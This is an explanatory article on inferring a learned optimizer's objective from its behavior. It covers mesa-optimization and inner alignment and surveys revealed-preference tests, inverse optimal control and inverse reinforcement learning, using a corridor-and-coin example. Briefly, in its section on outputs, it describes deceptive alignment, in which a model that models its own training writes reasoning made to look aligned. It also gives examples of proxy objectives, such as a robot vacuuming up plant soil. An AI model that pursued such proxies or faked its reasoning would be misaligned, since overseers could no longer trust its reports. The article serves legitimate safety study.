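# Inferring the Objective of a Learned Optimizer from Its Outputs

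## What does it mean to infer an optimizer's objective from its outputs?

Inferring the objective of a learned optimizer means using a trained AI system's outputs to work out what its internal search is directed at. Developers shape a modern system's behavior by choosing a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs score well. Sometimes the resulting system itself works by search, generating possible outputs, rating them, and picking one that rates highly. The problem arises because nobody wrote down the rating it uses, which may differ from the score the developers chose. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have each built methods for reasoning backwards from choices to objectives, which are the natural tools to try here.

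Much of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. When training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimizer; "learned optimizer" is the plainer name. Because the definition concerns the system's internal algorithm, behavior alone does not establish whether a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but does no searching itself, because its designer did the search.

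### How training can produce an optimizer

Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to build anything cleverer. Chess has far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues sketch the difference with a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment comes in N kinds of instance, each needing its own policy. Building a system that can do x bits of search while it runs costs f(x) bits, and whatever remains goes into ready-made rules, spread over the N kinds. Training then favors the x that maximizes the total applied to each instance:

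$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search takes ten bits to build. With five kinds of instance, using all of P for rules gives each kind 200 bits, while using it all for search gives each 100. With a hundred kinds, rules give each kind 10 bits and search still gives 100. Diversity therefore favors search, as does pressure towards short programs, because a general maze-solver can take less space to describe than the full list of turns through one long maze. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the argument beyond agents that act in a world to any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word.

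In 2019 this was mostly theory. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then, and thought it would be hard to check whether a given network was one. Researchers have since found a good example in Sokoban, a puzzle whose player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward, with no built-in planner. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design play better with extra time before the first move, but rules of thumb might have produced the same pattern as planning. So Bush and colleagues examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and found a map of where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. On levels with a short and a long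 path, they edited the activations to represent the long one. The agent then took it in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent after random edits of similar size. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the algorithm in another Sokoban network, which extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals and prunes those that hit obstacles.

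This is strong evidence of learned search and somewhat weaker evidence of a learned objective. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. Unlike the 2019 definition, theirs does not require a separate, explicit objective function. Hubinger and colleagues only assume that a system that searches also has a coherent objective, and they say this assumption needs more work.

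### A corridor with a coin

Picture a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts on square 3, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. Throughout training the designers leave a coin on square 5, and the agent learns to walk right. It may be pursuing the coin or it may be pursuing the right end of the corridor, and nobody who watches it train can tell which. (The corridor is a stripped-down CoinRun, a video game in which researchers have run the experiment on real networks.)

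The corridor is small enough to illustrate the standard vocabulary of decision problems, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full. A *state* is a complete description of the current situation, here the agent's square and the coin's position. An *action* is a step left or right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; in the corridor every step simply succeeds. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "step towards the coin". A *reward function* r assigns a number to each state and action, for instance 1 to any step that lands on the coin and 0 to all others. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less, through a factor β between 0 and 1. The value of following policy π from state s is the expected discounted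 total:

$$V_\pi(s) = E\big[\, r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the agent's first step from s under π, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With β at 0.9, an agent that walks straight from square 3 to the coin on square 5 earns nothing on its first step and 1 on its second, for a value of 0.9. If it first steps left and then turns back, it collects the coin on its fourth step, for a value of 0.729. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value from every state.

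Now suppose the coin can lie at either end. The agent still has a choice on squares 2, 3 and 4, with the coin on the left or on the right, which makes six states. Training includes only the three with the coin on the right. In those three, a reward for the coin and a reward for the right end are equal at every step, so they produce the same values and the same optimal policy. In the other three, their optimal policies move the agent in opposite directions.

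### Five objectives that are easy to confuse

| Objective | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | What the designers want the system to pursue | Fetch the coin, wherever it lies |
| Training | The score by which training selects the system | 1 for a step onto the coin |
| Internal | The objective the learned optimizer actually uses in its search | The coin, the right end, or something else |
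| Behavioral | The objective the system appears to pursue, as perfect inference from its behavior would give it | Depends on what the agent does when the coin is on the left |
| Proxy | An objective that agrees with the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere | Reach the right end |

Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective" and the internal one the "mesa-objective". In the corridor, the training objective captures the designers' intention well. If the designers had rewarded arrival at square 5 to save themselves trouble, the training objective would itself have been a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the training objective to the intention "outer alignment", and matching the internal objective to the training objective "inner alignment".

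The second match can fail because training has no direct grip on the internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested maximizations, on the simplifying assumption that the learned optimizer plans perfectly:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; E\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; E\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the system's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. The internal objective O_mesa affects the training score only through that policy, so two internal objectives that lead to the same policy in training earn the same score. Other pressures, such as a bias towards simple solutions, might still determine which one the system learns, but not necessarily the one the designers intended.

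An observer who knows every reward an agent received may still be unable to infer its internal objective. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the training objective rewards a lit lamp, and the only way to light it is to press a button, which turns it on ten seconds later. The observer can work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press as often as they can, so the observer can't tell from the agent's behavior and rewards which of the two objectives it has.

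Some proxy objectives are more harmful than reaching the end of a corridor. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well while floors are the easiest source of dust, but when it finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from a policy) would recover. Even a bottle cap has one, since its behavior is optimal for the objective "1 for doing what a bottle cap does, 0 otherwise", but nobody could use that objective to predict anything they didn't already know. A real optimizer's behavioral objective should be more informative, because a search directed at the internal objective produced the behavior, but the two objectives can still differ. Hubinger and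 colleagues describe a robot whose internal objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly models dirt as destroyed once it has cleaned it up. It behaves like a robot that pursues clean rooms, at least until its model of the world improves. The definition also refers to a single objective, when in practice many usually fit the same behavior.

### Three sources of methods

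The oldest of the three families comes from economics. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first. The data are prices and purchases, and Afriat's theorem of 1967 showed that a finite list of them is enough. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control in the 1960s, which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a formula that turns measurements of a machine into adjustments, and Kalman's data were the law and a linear model of the machine. Researchers under a NASA contract applied the idea to people steering by hand, assuming that the person's control was optimal and computing in what sense it might be. *Algorithms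 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) began the machine-learning family by posing the same question for sequences of decisions. Two of its algorithms take an agent's entire policy as input, and the third takes a finite set of observed trajectories.

Much of the later work on inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from human demonstrations in order to train a machine with it, rather than to diagnose the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust's largest example fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. With a learned optimizer, the machine is the one being observed. Its developer is in some ways better placed than an economist, because the developer can restart the network from any state, vary one detail, and repeat the trial thousands of times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy,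 2025) similarly contrasts the revealed-preference setting, where the observer probes the system and records its responses, with classical inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer passively takes a policy as given.

### Three things one might ask of the data

Krishnamurthy distinguishes between whether a system is maximizing anything and, if so, what it is maximizing, two questions that people often merge. Krishnamurthy's running example is an adversary's radar that adapts to the drone it is tracking.

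The answer to the first question depends on which objectives are allowed. A reward of zero for every step makes every policy in the corridor optimal, so if that objective is allowed, every agent passes the test. The equivalent in the revealed-preference setting is a constant utility, which Krishnamurthy rules out by requiring utility to rise with every component of the response. In the corridor, one could allow only objectives that put a positive reward on one or both ends and zero elsewhere. An agent that paced between squares 3 and 4 forever would then fail, since it would never collect a reward. Behavior that passes is rationalizable, meaning that at least one allowed objective fits it. Passing does not show that the system searches, because a six-entry table that lists one step for each state would also pass if its entries matched the choices of a coin-seeker.

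Recovering the objectives that fit is a larger task, and its result should be reported as a set. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate of a utility function is not useful, because any increasing transformation of the utility leads to the same choices, but that the set can still yield predictions. Ng and Russell also found that many rewards fit the same behavior, which they called degeneracy. They narrowed the options with heuristics that prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives one answer, but the preference comes from the analyst and adds no evidence about the system. In the corridor example, suppose the agent's reward gives weight w to the coin and 1 − w to the right end. Every w from 0 to 1 fits the training behavior. If the agent also walks left from all three squares when the coin is on the left, w must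 be at least about 0.55 (from square 4 the coin is three steps away and the right end only one). Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore leaves a range of possible values for w.

A developer often needs only to take one candidate objective and try to refute it. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment in roughly these terms. Value learning tries to infer an agent's unknown utility function from its behavior, whereas in inner alignment the developer already has an objective in mind and must test the system enough to be sure that it has that one. One test can be enough to refute a candidate. If we move the coin to square 1 and a competent agent steps right from square 3, the coin is not its objective. The agent has to be competent because a step in the wrong direction might otherwise be a blunder. Confirming a candidate is much harder. A step left rules out the right end as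 the objective, but the agent might still be approaching anything round and yellow.

### What counts as an output

Outputs are whatever the system emits: moves in a game, answers to questions, commands to other software, and the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Activations and weights, the parameters learned in training, do not count, so the Sokoban experiments did not work from outputs. The restriction is partly practical, because people outside a developer often have no access to activations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). It also limits what can be inferred. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical input–output behavior may run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. If the two match only on the inputs somebody has tried, a better-chosen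 input may separate them. If they match on every possible input, no output can separate them, but the difference also never affects what they do.

Written reasoning is the most interesting item on the list because some of the search may take place in it. Language models do plan a little without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that Qwen-3 models represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a" before it. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured how many steps models could plan in a simple graph search within a single forward pass, the one run through the network that yields the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, reached seven. If those results carry over to harder problems, a language model that searches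 further than that probably does so in its written text, where an observer can see which options it considered and which it dropped, details that its choices alone rarely reveal. But the text is still an output that training may have shaped, and a system that pursues some other objective and models its own training (known as deceptive alignment) could write whatever reasoning makes it look aligned.

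## When can behavior refute the claim that a system is optimizing?

Behavior can refute the claim that a system is optimizing only if the claim rules out some objectives in advance. Otherwise, an observer can wait to see what the system does and then say that its objective was to do exactly that. The bottle cap in the earlier example was assigned its objective this way. The same method works for nearly any system, although it needs a small change in the corridor example.

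Suppose the agent always steps right, and an observer proposes a reward of 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left. Walking from square 3 to the right end, where the episode ends, earns 1 and then 0.9, for a total of 1.9. An agent that shuttled between squares 3 and 4 forever would earn 1 on every other step, or about 5.3 in total after discounting. So always stepping right is not optimal even for a reward made to fit it. The observer can fix this by assigning a reward of 0 to each step the agent's policy prescribes and −1 to any other. Following the policy then totals 0, and any departure totals less. The same method makes any fixed rule optimal in any environment, whether the rule came from search, a printed table or a jammed motor. An observer who allows every reward function therefore learns nothing from finding one that fits.

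### The dispute over coherence arguments

In AI safety, this point came up in an argument about whether the mathematics of rational choice shows that advanced AI will have goals. Coherence arguments start from the fact that people with circular preferences can lose money. Someone who will pay a penny to trade a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry can end up with the fruit they started with, three pennies poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a formal version of this idea, that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would have eliminated such losses, so it would be a utility maximizer and therefore goal-directed.

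*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, from two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. For example, a robot that drives its motors with a random-number generator isn't goal-directed, but whatever sequence of movements it makes maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other.

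According to the same comment, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describing a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Shah's construction needs a utility function over whole histories, including the system's own actions, but the twitching robot does not fit Grace's description because it favors no outcome in the ordinary sense.

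There are good reasons to expect trained systems to have preferences over outcomes. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on what it achieves, which makes it less likely to learn a preference for running in circles. A policy with no pattern would also need an impossibly large table to store it. But the axioms alone do not imply these facts about training and storage. I think Shah is right about the logic, and the replies are right that an extra premise is often available. That premise helps us infer a system's objective because it rules out other objectives.

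Limiting rewards to outcomes may still not rule out any fixed policy. If the coin stays on the right and the reward depends only on the square the agent reaches, the agent has two possible steps from each of squares 2, 3 and 4. That gives eight fixed policies, and each is the unique optimum for some such reward. For example, one policy goes left from square 2, right from square 3 and left from square 4. It is optimal if reaching square 1 earns a reward of 10.5, reaching square 3 or 4 earns 1, and reaching square 2 or 5 earns nothing. With β at 0.9, moving back and forth between squares 3 and 4 is worth 10. From square 2, the agent does better to take the 10.5, but from square 3 that reward is two steps away and worth only 9.45.

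Every policy passes because no two squares offer the same choice. Suppose we add a square 6 that, like square 3, has exits to squares 2 and 4. If an agent goes to square 2 from square 3 but to square 4 from square 6, a reward that depends only on the square reached cannot explain both steps, unless the agent is indifferent between squares 2 and 4. An observer could save the hypothesis by treating "square 2, reached from square 3" and "square 2, reached from square 6" as different outcomes, but that is a step back towards rewarding histories. Any test of this kind requires first deciding which outcomes count as the same.

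### Afriat's test

Economists get their overlapping choices from budgets. At each observation t, a buyer faces prices p_t and chooses a bundle x_t, which is a list of quantities. The cost of bundle x_s at those prices is p_t · x_s, each price times each quantity, added up. By Samuelson's rule, the buyer directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if x_s would have cost no more. Preferences can also run through a chain: x_t over x_r, and x_r over x_s. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids a particular kind of loop. Suppose the choices reveal, in one step or several, that the buyer prefers x_t to x_s. Then on the occasion when the buyer chose x_s, x_t must have cost at least as much:

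$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s$$

Two purchases are enough to violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a system buys 4 units of one good and 1 of another at prices (2, 1), then buys 1 unit of the first and 4 of the second at prices (1, 2). It spends 9 each time, when the other bundle would have cost only 6. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (4, 1) over (1, 4), and the second reveals the reverse. No utility function can explain both purchases if it depends only on the quantities and a little more of some good always increases it.

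Afriat's theorem covers any finite number of observations. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, three conditions are equivalent: the data satisfy GARP; some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains every choice; and there are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t positive, such that for all pairs of observations

$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

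Here u_t is the utility of the bundle x_t chosen at observation t, and λ_t is the utility the buyer would have gained from one more unit of money at that point. The inequality holds because, with diminishing returns, switching from x_t to x_s cannot add more utility than λ_t times the extra spending.

The prices and bundles are known numbers, so the unknowns u and λ appear only with fixed coefficients. That makes the whole system a linear program, a type of problem for which standard software either finds a solution or proves that there is none. (Multiplying a solution by a positive constant gives another solution, so one can replace "λ_t is positive" with "λ_t is at least 1".) A hundred observations give 200 unknowns and 9,900 inequalities, a small job for a computer. In the two-purchase example, the inequalities are

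$$u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$$

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

When the program has a solution, that solution gives a utility function that fits the observed choices. Each observation t defines a flat surface, u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t), and the utility of any bundle x is the height of the lowest surface at x. Any bundle the buyer could have afforded at observation t has utility at most u_t, the utility of x_t, so x_t was a best choice.

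The theorem also shows which assumptions restrict the behavior that can count as optimizing. Concavity adds no restriction because, as Andrews notes, data that fit any utility function under which every bundle has a slightly better one nearby also fit a continuous, increasing and concave one. The assumptions that can fail are that more of something is always worth having, that the same utility function applies throughout, and that utility depends only on the goods. The system in the example bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If it treats a high price as a sign of quality, it may be optimizing an objective outside the class.

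Andrews proposes running the test on language models by giving a model a role and a budget, having it divide the budget among goods at various prices, and checking its answers. No human needs to label the answers as right or wrong, and the examiner can generate as many problems as needed.

### A test for controllers

Kalman's question concerned a control law and a model of a machine. A simple machine shows how a law can fail to be optimal. Let x be the machine's deviation from its proper position. Without control, x grows at a rate equal to x. A controller applies a correction u = −kx, where k is the strength of the response, and any k above 1 returns the machine to its proper position. Could the controller be minimizing a weighted sum of squared deviation and squared effort, totaled over time?

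$$\text{cost} = \int_0^\infty \big( q\,x^2 + r\,u^2 \big)\, dt, \qquad q \ge 0,\; r > 0$$

From a starting deviation of 1, a controller with k = 1.5 produces a total squared deviation of 1 and a total squared effort of 2.25. With k = 2, the totals are 0.5 and 2. The weaker controller does worse on both totals because it corrects the deviation more slowly, so no choice of weights on deviation and effort can make it optimal. The same is true for every k between 1 and 2. Every k from 2 upwards is optimal for some pair of weights.

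Kalman found the general rule. A stable control law is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when its return difference has a size of at least 1 at every frequency. To get the return difference, send an oscillating signal once around the feedback loop and compare what comes back with what went in. A size below 1 at some frequency means that the feedback there amplifies disturbances it ought to reduce. For the example machine, at frequency ω, the squared size is

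$$\frac{(k-1)^2 + \omega^2}{1 + \omega^2}$$

This is at least 1 for every ω when k is 2 or more. At k = 1.5 and ω = 0, the size itself is only 0.5.

For machines with several variables, *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that a computer can check directly. Once the control law is known, the conditions for optimality are linear in the unknown cost matrices, much as Afriat's inequalities are linear in utilities. If a solver proves that no cost matrices satisfy these conditions, the controller is not optimal for any cost of this form. Palan and colleagues used the condition to help fit controllers to a few noisy demonstrations. In simulations on small random systems, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost, but fitting with the condition never did.

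The cost above has no term that multiplies x by u, and allowing one makes the claim of optimality much harder to refute. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, allow such cross terms and prove that every linear controller that stabilizes its machine is then optimal for some quadratic cost. One of their proofs starts from the cost (u + kx)², which is zero when the controller follows its own law and positive otherwise. Like the bottle cap's objective, this cost is lowest when the system does what it already does. Zanon and Bemporad then convert it into a cost that is positive whenever the deviation or the adjustment is nonzero, so it looks like an ordinary cost. They wanted an optimizing controller that would behave like an existing, well-tuned one until a safety limit came into play. But for an observer, their theorem means that finding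 a controller "optimal for some quadratic cost" may show only that it is stable.

### A test for choosers who may not be paying attention

A chooser with consistent preferences may still make inconsistent choices if looking closely takes too much effort. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, test for this possibility without assuming anything about how much effort attention takes. Their test requires knowing how often the chooser takes each action in each state of the world, which for a neural network means running many trials.

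Two conditions must hold if a chooser is optimizing both its actions and its attention. Under "no improving action switches", each action must be the best available given what the chooser seems to have known at the time. An observer can estimate that knowledge from how often each state held when the chooser took the action. Under "no improving attention cycles", reassigning the chooser's ways of paying attention among the decision problems must not raise the total payoff.

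Some behavior cannot be optimal under any attention cost. For example, a chooser might face two problems, each with two equally likely states to identify and no payoff for a wrong answer. In the first problem, a correct answer pays 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, and the chooser is right two-thirds of the time. In the second, a correct answer pays 10 in either state, and the chooser is right three-quarters of the time. The average payoffs are 10 and 7½, for a total of 17½. If the chooser swapped the two levels of attention, looking more carefully where more is at stake, the averages would be 11¼ and 6⅔, for a total of 17 11/12. The total attention cost would be the same, so no attention cost can explain the original choice.

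Caplin and Dean prove that data satisfying both conditions always fit some cost of attention, so data that fit none must fail at least one condition. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) connects this result to the consumer's problem by proving that the condition on attention cycles is a special case of GARP.

In that example the observer knows the payoffs, which is rarely true of a learned optimizer. Caplin and Dean also allow unknown payoffs, but exclude constant utility functions, which would fit any behavior. For example, a system might have three buttons. Button A gives prize x in state 1 and prize y in state 2, B does the reverse, and C always gives x. Offered all three, the system works out the state and presses whichever of A and B gives x. Offered only A and B, it always presses A. The first set of choices implies that it prefers x to y. It also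 implies that working out the state doesn't reduce its utility, since otherwise it would have pressed C and gotten x without doing so. But then it should also have worked out the state when offered only A and B. The contradiction holds for any values of x and y, provided the system is not indifferent between them.

The same kind of data can refute one model of optimizing and be consistent with another. In one of Caplin and Dean's experiments, people looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red. They could choose an option that paid 23 in both cases, or one that paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. The payoffs differed so little that counting the balls was hardly worthwhile. The experimenters then added a third option that paid as much as 40 with 49 red balls and as little as 0 with 51. This made counting worthwhile, and people who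 concluded that there were 51 red balls now had a reason to choose the option that paid 25. Adding the third option therefore made people more likely to choose an existing one. This can happen if people decide how closely to look, but not if they draw a utility function at random and pick the best option under it, because then a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones.

### How easily could the system have passed?

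Passing a GARP test is weak evidence of optimization if almost any choices would have passed. The economist Stephen Bronars suggested checking this by simulating random choices on the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP. For example, a system could face the prices from the worked example, with 9 to spend each time, and pick a random point along each budget line. Its choices violate GARP only if it buys more than 3 units of each good when that good is the expensive one. This happens a third of the time for each good, so random choices fail one time in nine and pass the other eight.

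More data can make the test much harder to pass by chance. A system that chooses at random passes only about 3 percent of the time if it faces each budget ten times. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, repetition adds nothing, and the examiner needs different budgets instead. The budgets also have to cross. If the second one were 20, the system could afford everything on the second occasion that it could buy on the first, but its second purchase would always have been out of reach on the first, so no violation would be possible. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 came very close to passing tests of this kind, but those tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews expects tests with more of both to be more demanding.

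Bronars's check rates a particular set of questions, whereas Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, rate the theory being tested. They imagine a researcher who wants to confirm a theory and might pick questions it cannot fail. Each question offers a choice between two options. The theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of questions she can choose such that the theory fits every possible pattern of answers. If she asks even one more, some pattern of answers would refute the theory, whichever questions she picks.

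The dimension varies widely between theories. The theory that a person assigns probabilities to states of the world and picks the option with the higher expected payoff has a dimension equal to the number of states. With 10 states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy Bob. Two well-known generalizations of this theory are meant to explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. In Choquet expected utility, the weights that a person gives to events need not add up like probabilities. Bob needs more than 250 questions to test this theory with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. In max–min expected utility, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. With three or more states, this theory has infinite dimension, so no number of questions is enough on its own.

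The theory that a chooser merely has some consistent ranking also has infinite VC dimension. Alice can ask a thousand questions about two thousand different items, and some ranking will fit whatever answers she gets, because no two questions share an option. Three questions that do share options can refute the theory, if the chooser picks apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples. A random chooser would still pass this test three times out of four. Because the dimension is infinite, Alice can't rely on the number of questions without looking at their design. She also can't judge how testable a theory is by counting its adjustable parameters, because, as Basu and Echenique point out, some theories with a single parameter have infinite dimension.

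### Reading the result for a learned optimizer

If a system fails a consistency test, at least one of four assumptions is false: that it has an objective in the stated class, that it kept the same objective throughout, that it understood the options as the examiner did, and that it made no slips. Economists handle slips with an efficiency index that measures how far the choices are from passing. A language model may reasonably choose differently as a retirement planner and as a parent buying groceries, so Andrews recommends testing for consistency within a single role. Even a system that clearly fails may still be searching. A network could search hard using ratings that contradict one another, or it could pursue victory at chess with complete consistency and spend a grocery budget at random. A developer who worries about a particular objective therefore has to test choices that bear on it.

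Satisfying the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is no better evidence of search than passing the corridor test, which a six-entry table could do. A program that spends half of its budget on each of two goods needs only a couple of divisions and never compares bundles. Yet its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities, so they satisfy GARP on any set of budgets.

Passing a demanding test justifies treating the system as if it had an objective, at least for choices like those in the test. Andrews points out that because GARP is both necessary and sufficient, no further test of the same data can reject a system that has passed. The objective could still be terrible. The next step is to work out which objectives fit the data.

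## Which objectives fit the behavior, and what stays undetermined?

For several common kinds of problem, an observer with a complete and error-free record of a system's choices can compute every objective that fits them. Usually a great many objectives fit, and more data of the same kind does not reduce the number. This ambiguity matters only if those objectives disagree about something the observer needs to know.

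### Working backwards from a linear program

The simplest case is a system that maximizes a weighted sum of two nonnegative quantities, x and y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 8 and 3x + y ≤ 9. The system chooses x = 2 and y = 3. The observer knows the limits and wants to find every objective ax + by, with a > 0, that this choice maximizes.

The choice uses up both limits exactly. Multiply the first limit by a nonnegative weight μ₁ and the second by μ₂, then add them:

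$$\mu_1 (x + 2y) + \mu_2 (3x + y) \;\le\; 8\mu_1 + 9\mu_2$$

If the left side equals ax + by, no permitted choice can score more than 8μ₁ + 9μ₂, and (2, 3) is optimal because it scores exactly that. The left side equals ax + by when a = μ₁ + 3μ₂ and b = 2μ₁ + μ₂, which gives μ₁ = (3b − a)/5 and μ₂ = (2a − b)/5. Both weights are nonnegative when b/a lies between 1/3 and 2. Outside that range, another corner scores higher. For instance, x + 3y is 11 at (2, 3) and 12 at (0, 4).

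The weights are the dual variables of the linear program. Each is the amount the best score would rise if its limit were one unit looser. By strong duality, every optimal choice has such weights, so the range from 1/3 to 2 includes every objective that fits. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) sets up the general problem in the same way, as a search for an objective and dual variables that together prove the observed choice optimal. *Inverse Learning* (2020) gives the geometric version, in which a choice is optimal for every objective in the cone spanned by the limits it uses up. Here the cone lies between the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1). A limit with room to spare gets a weight of zero, so if the system had chosen (1, 1), which uses up no limit, only a = b = 0 would fit.

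A second choice under different limits can narrow the range. Suppose the limits change to x + y ≤ 4 and x + 4y ≤ 10, and the system chooses (2, 2). This choice also uses up both limits and fits any b/a from 1 to 4, so an objective that fits both choices must have b/a between 1 and 2. If the system had chosen (0, 2.5) instead, b/a would have to be at least 4, and no linear objective with positive a would fit both choices.

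Ratios at the ends of a range fit the behavior less well than those inside it. When b/a is exactly 2, every point between (2, 3) and (0, 4) scores the same under the first limits, so the objective is consistent with the observed choice but doesn't predict it. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) distinguishes an optimistic version of the problem, in which at least one optimal solution must match the target, from a pessimistic version, in which all of them must. Under the all-zero objective, every choice ties. *Inverse Optimization* excludes this objective by fixing the overall size of the coefficients.

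### The inequalities for a policy

In a sequence of decisions, the value of a step depends on the steps that follow. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They relied on the fact that a policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. For every state s and action a, this means

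$$r(s,\pi(s)) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V_\pi(s') \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

where p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The value V_π is not an additional unknown, because it is a sum of rewards multiplied by known numbers, namely how often the agent will take each step, after discounting. Each inequality is therefore linear in the rewards, as Afriat's were in utilities.

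To apply this to the corridor, let the coin be worth c, the right end e and the left end l, with no reward for any other step. In training the coin lies on square 5, so the agent collects c + e there. With β = 0.9, stepping right from squares 3 and 4 is optimal as long as c + e is not negative. From square 2, walking right is worth 0.81(c + e) and stepping left is worth l, so l can be at most 0.81(c + e).

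Because c and e appear only as a sum, the behavior fits a reward of 1 for the coin alone or for the right end alone. It also fits 3 for the coin and −2 for the right end, or −2 for the coin and 3 for the right end. An agent with the last of these objectives would move away from a coin placed anywhere else. The left end could be worth 80 percent as much as the right end with the coin on it. The only reward could also be −1 for reaching the left end, although an agent with that objective would do just as well by pacing between squares 3 and 4 forever. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A.

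Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two fitting rewards also fits, so the fitting rewards form a convex set. Multiplying a fitting reward by any positive number gives another one, so the set is also unbounded. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since both sides of every inequality are then zero. In a problem that never ends, any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal. This fails in the corridor, where an agent that earned 1 for every step would avoid both ends to keep collecting it.

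*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that software may return one of these uninformative rewards if nothing excludes them. It suggests penalizing rewards that make actions the demonstrators never took look optimal, or choosing the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy believed to be much worse. Both methods add assumptions. In the corridor, the first would exclude the reward of −1 for the left end, on the assumption that an agent that never paces would lose reward by pacing. But the agent might be indifferent between pacing and not pacing, and break ties by stepping right.

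### Policies with some randomness

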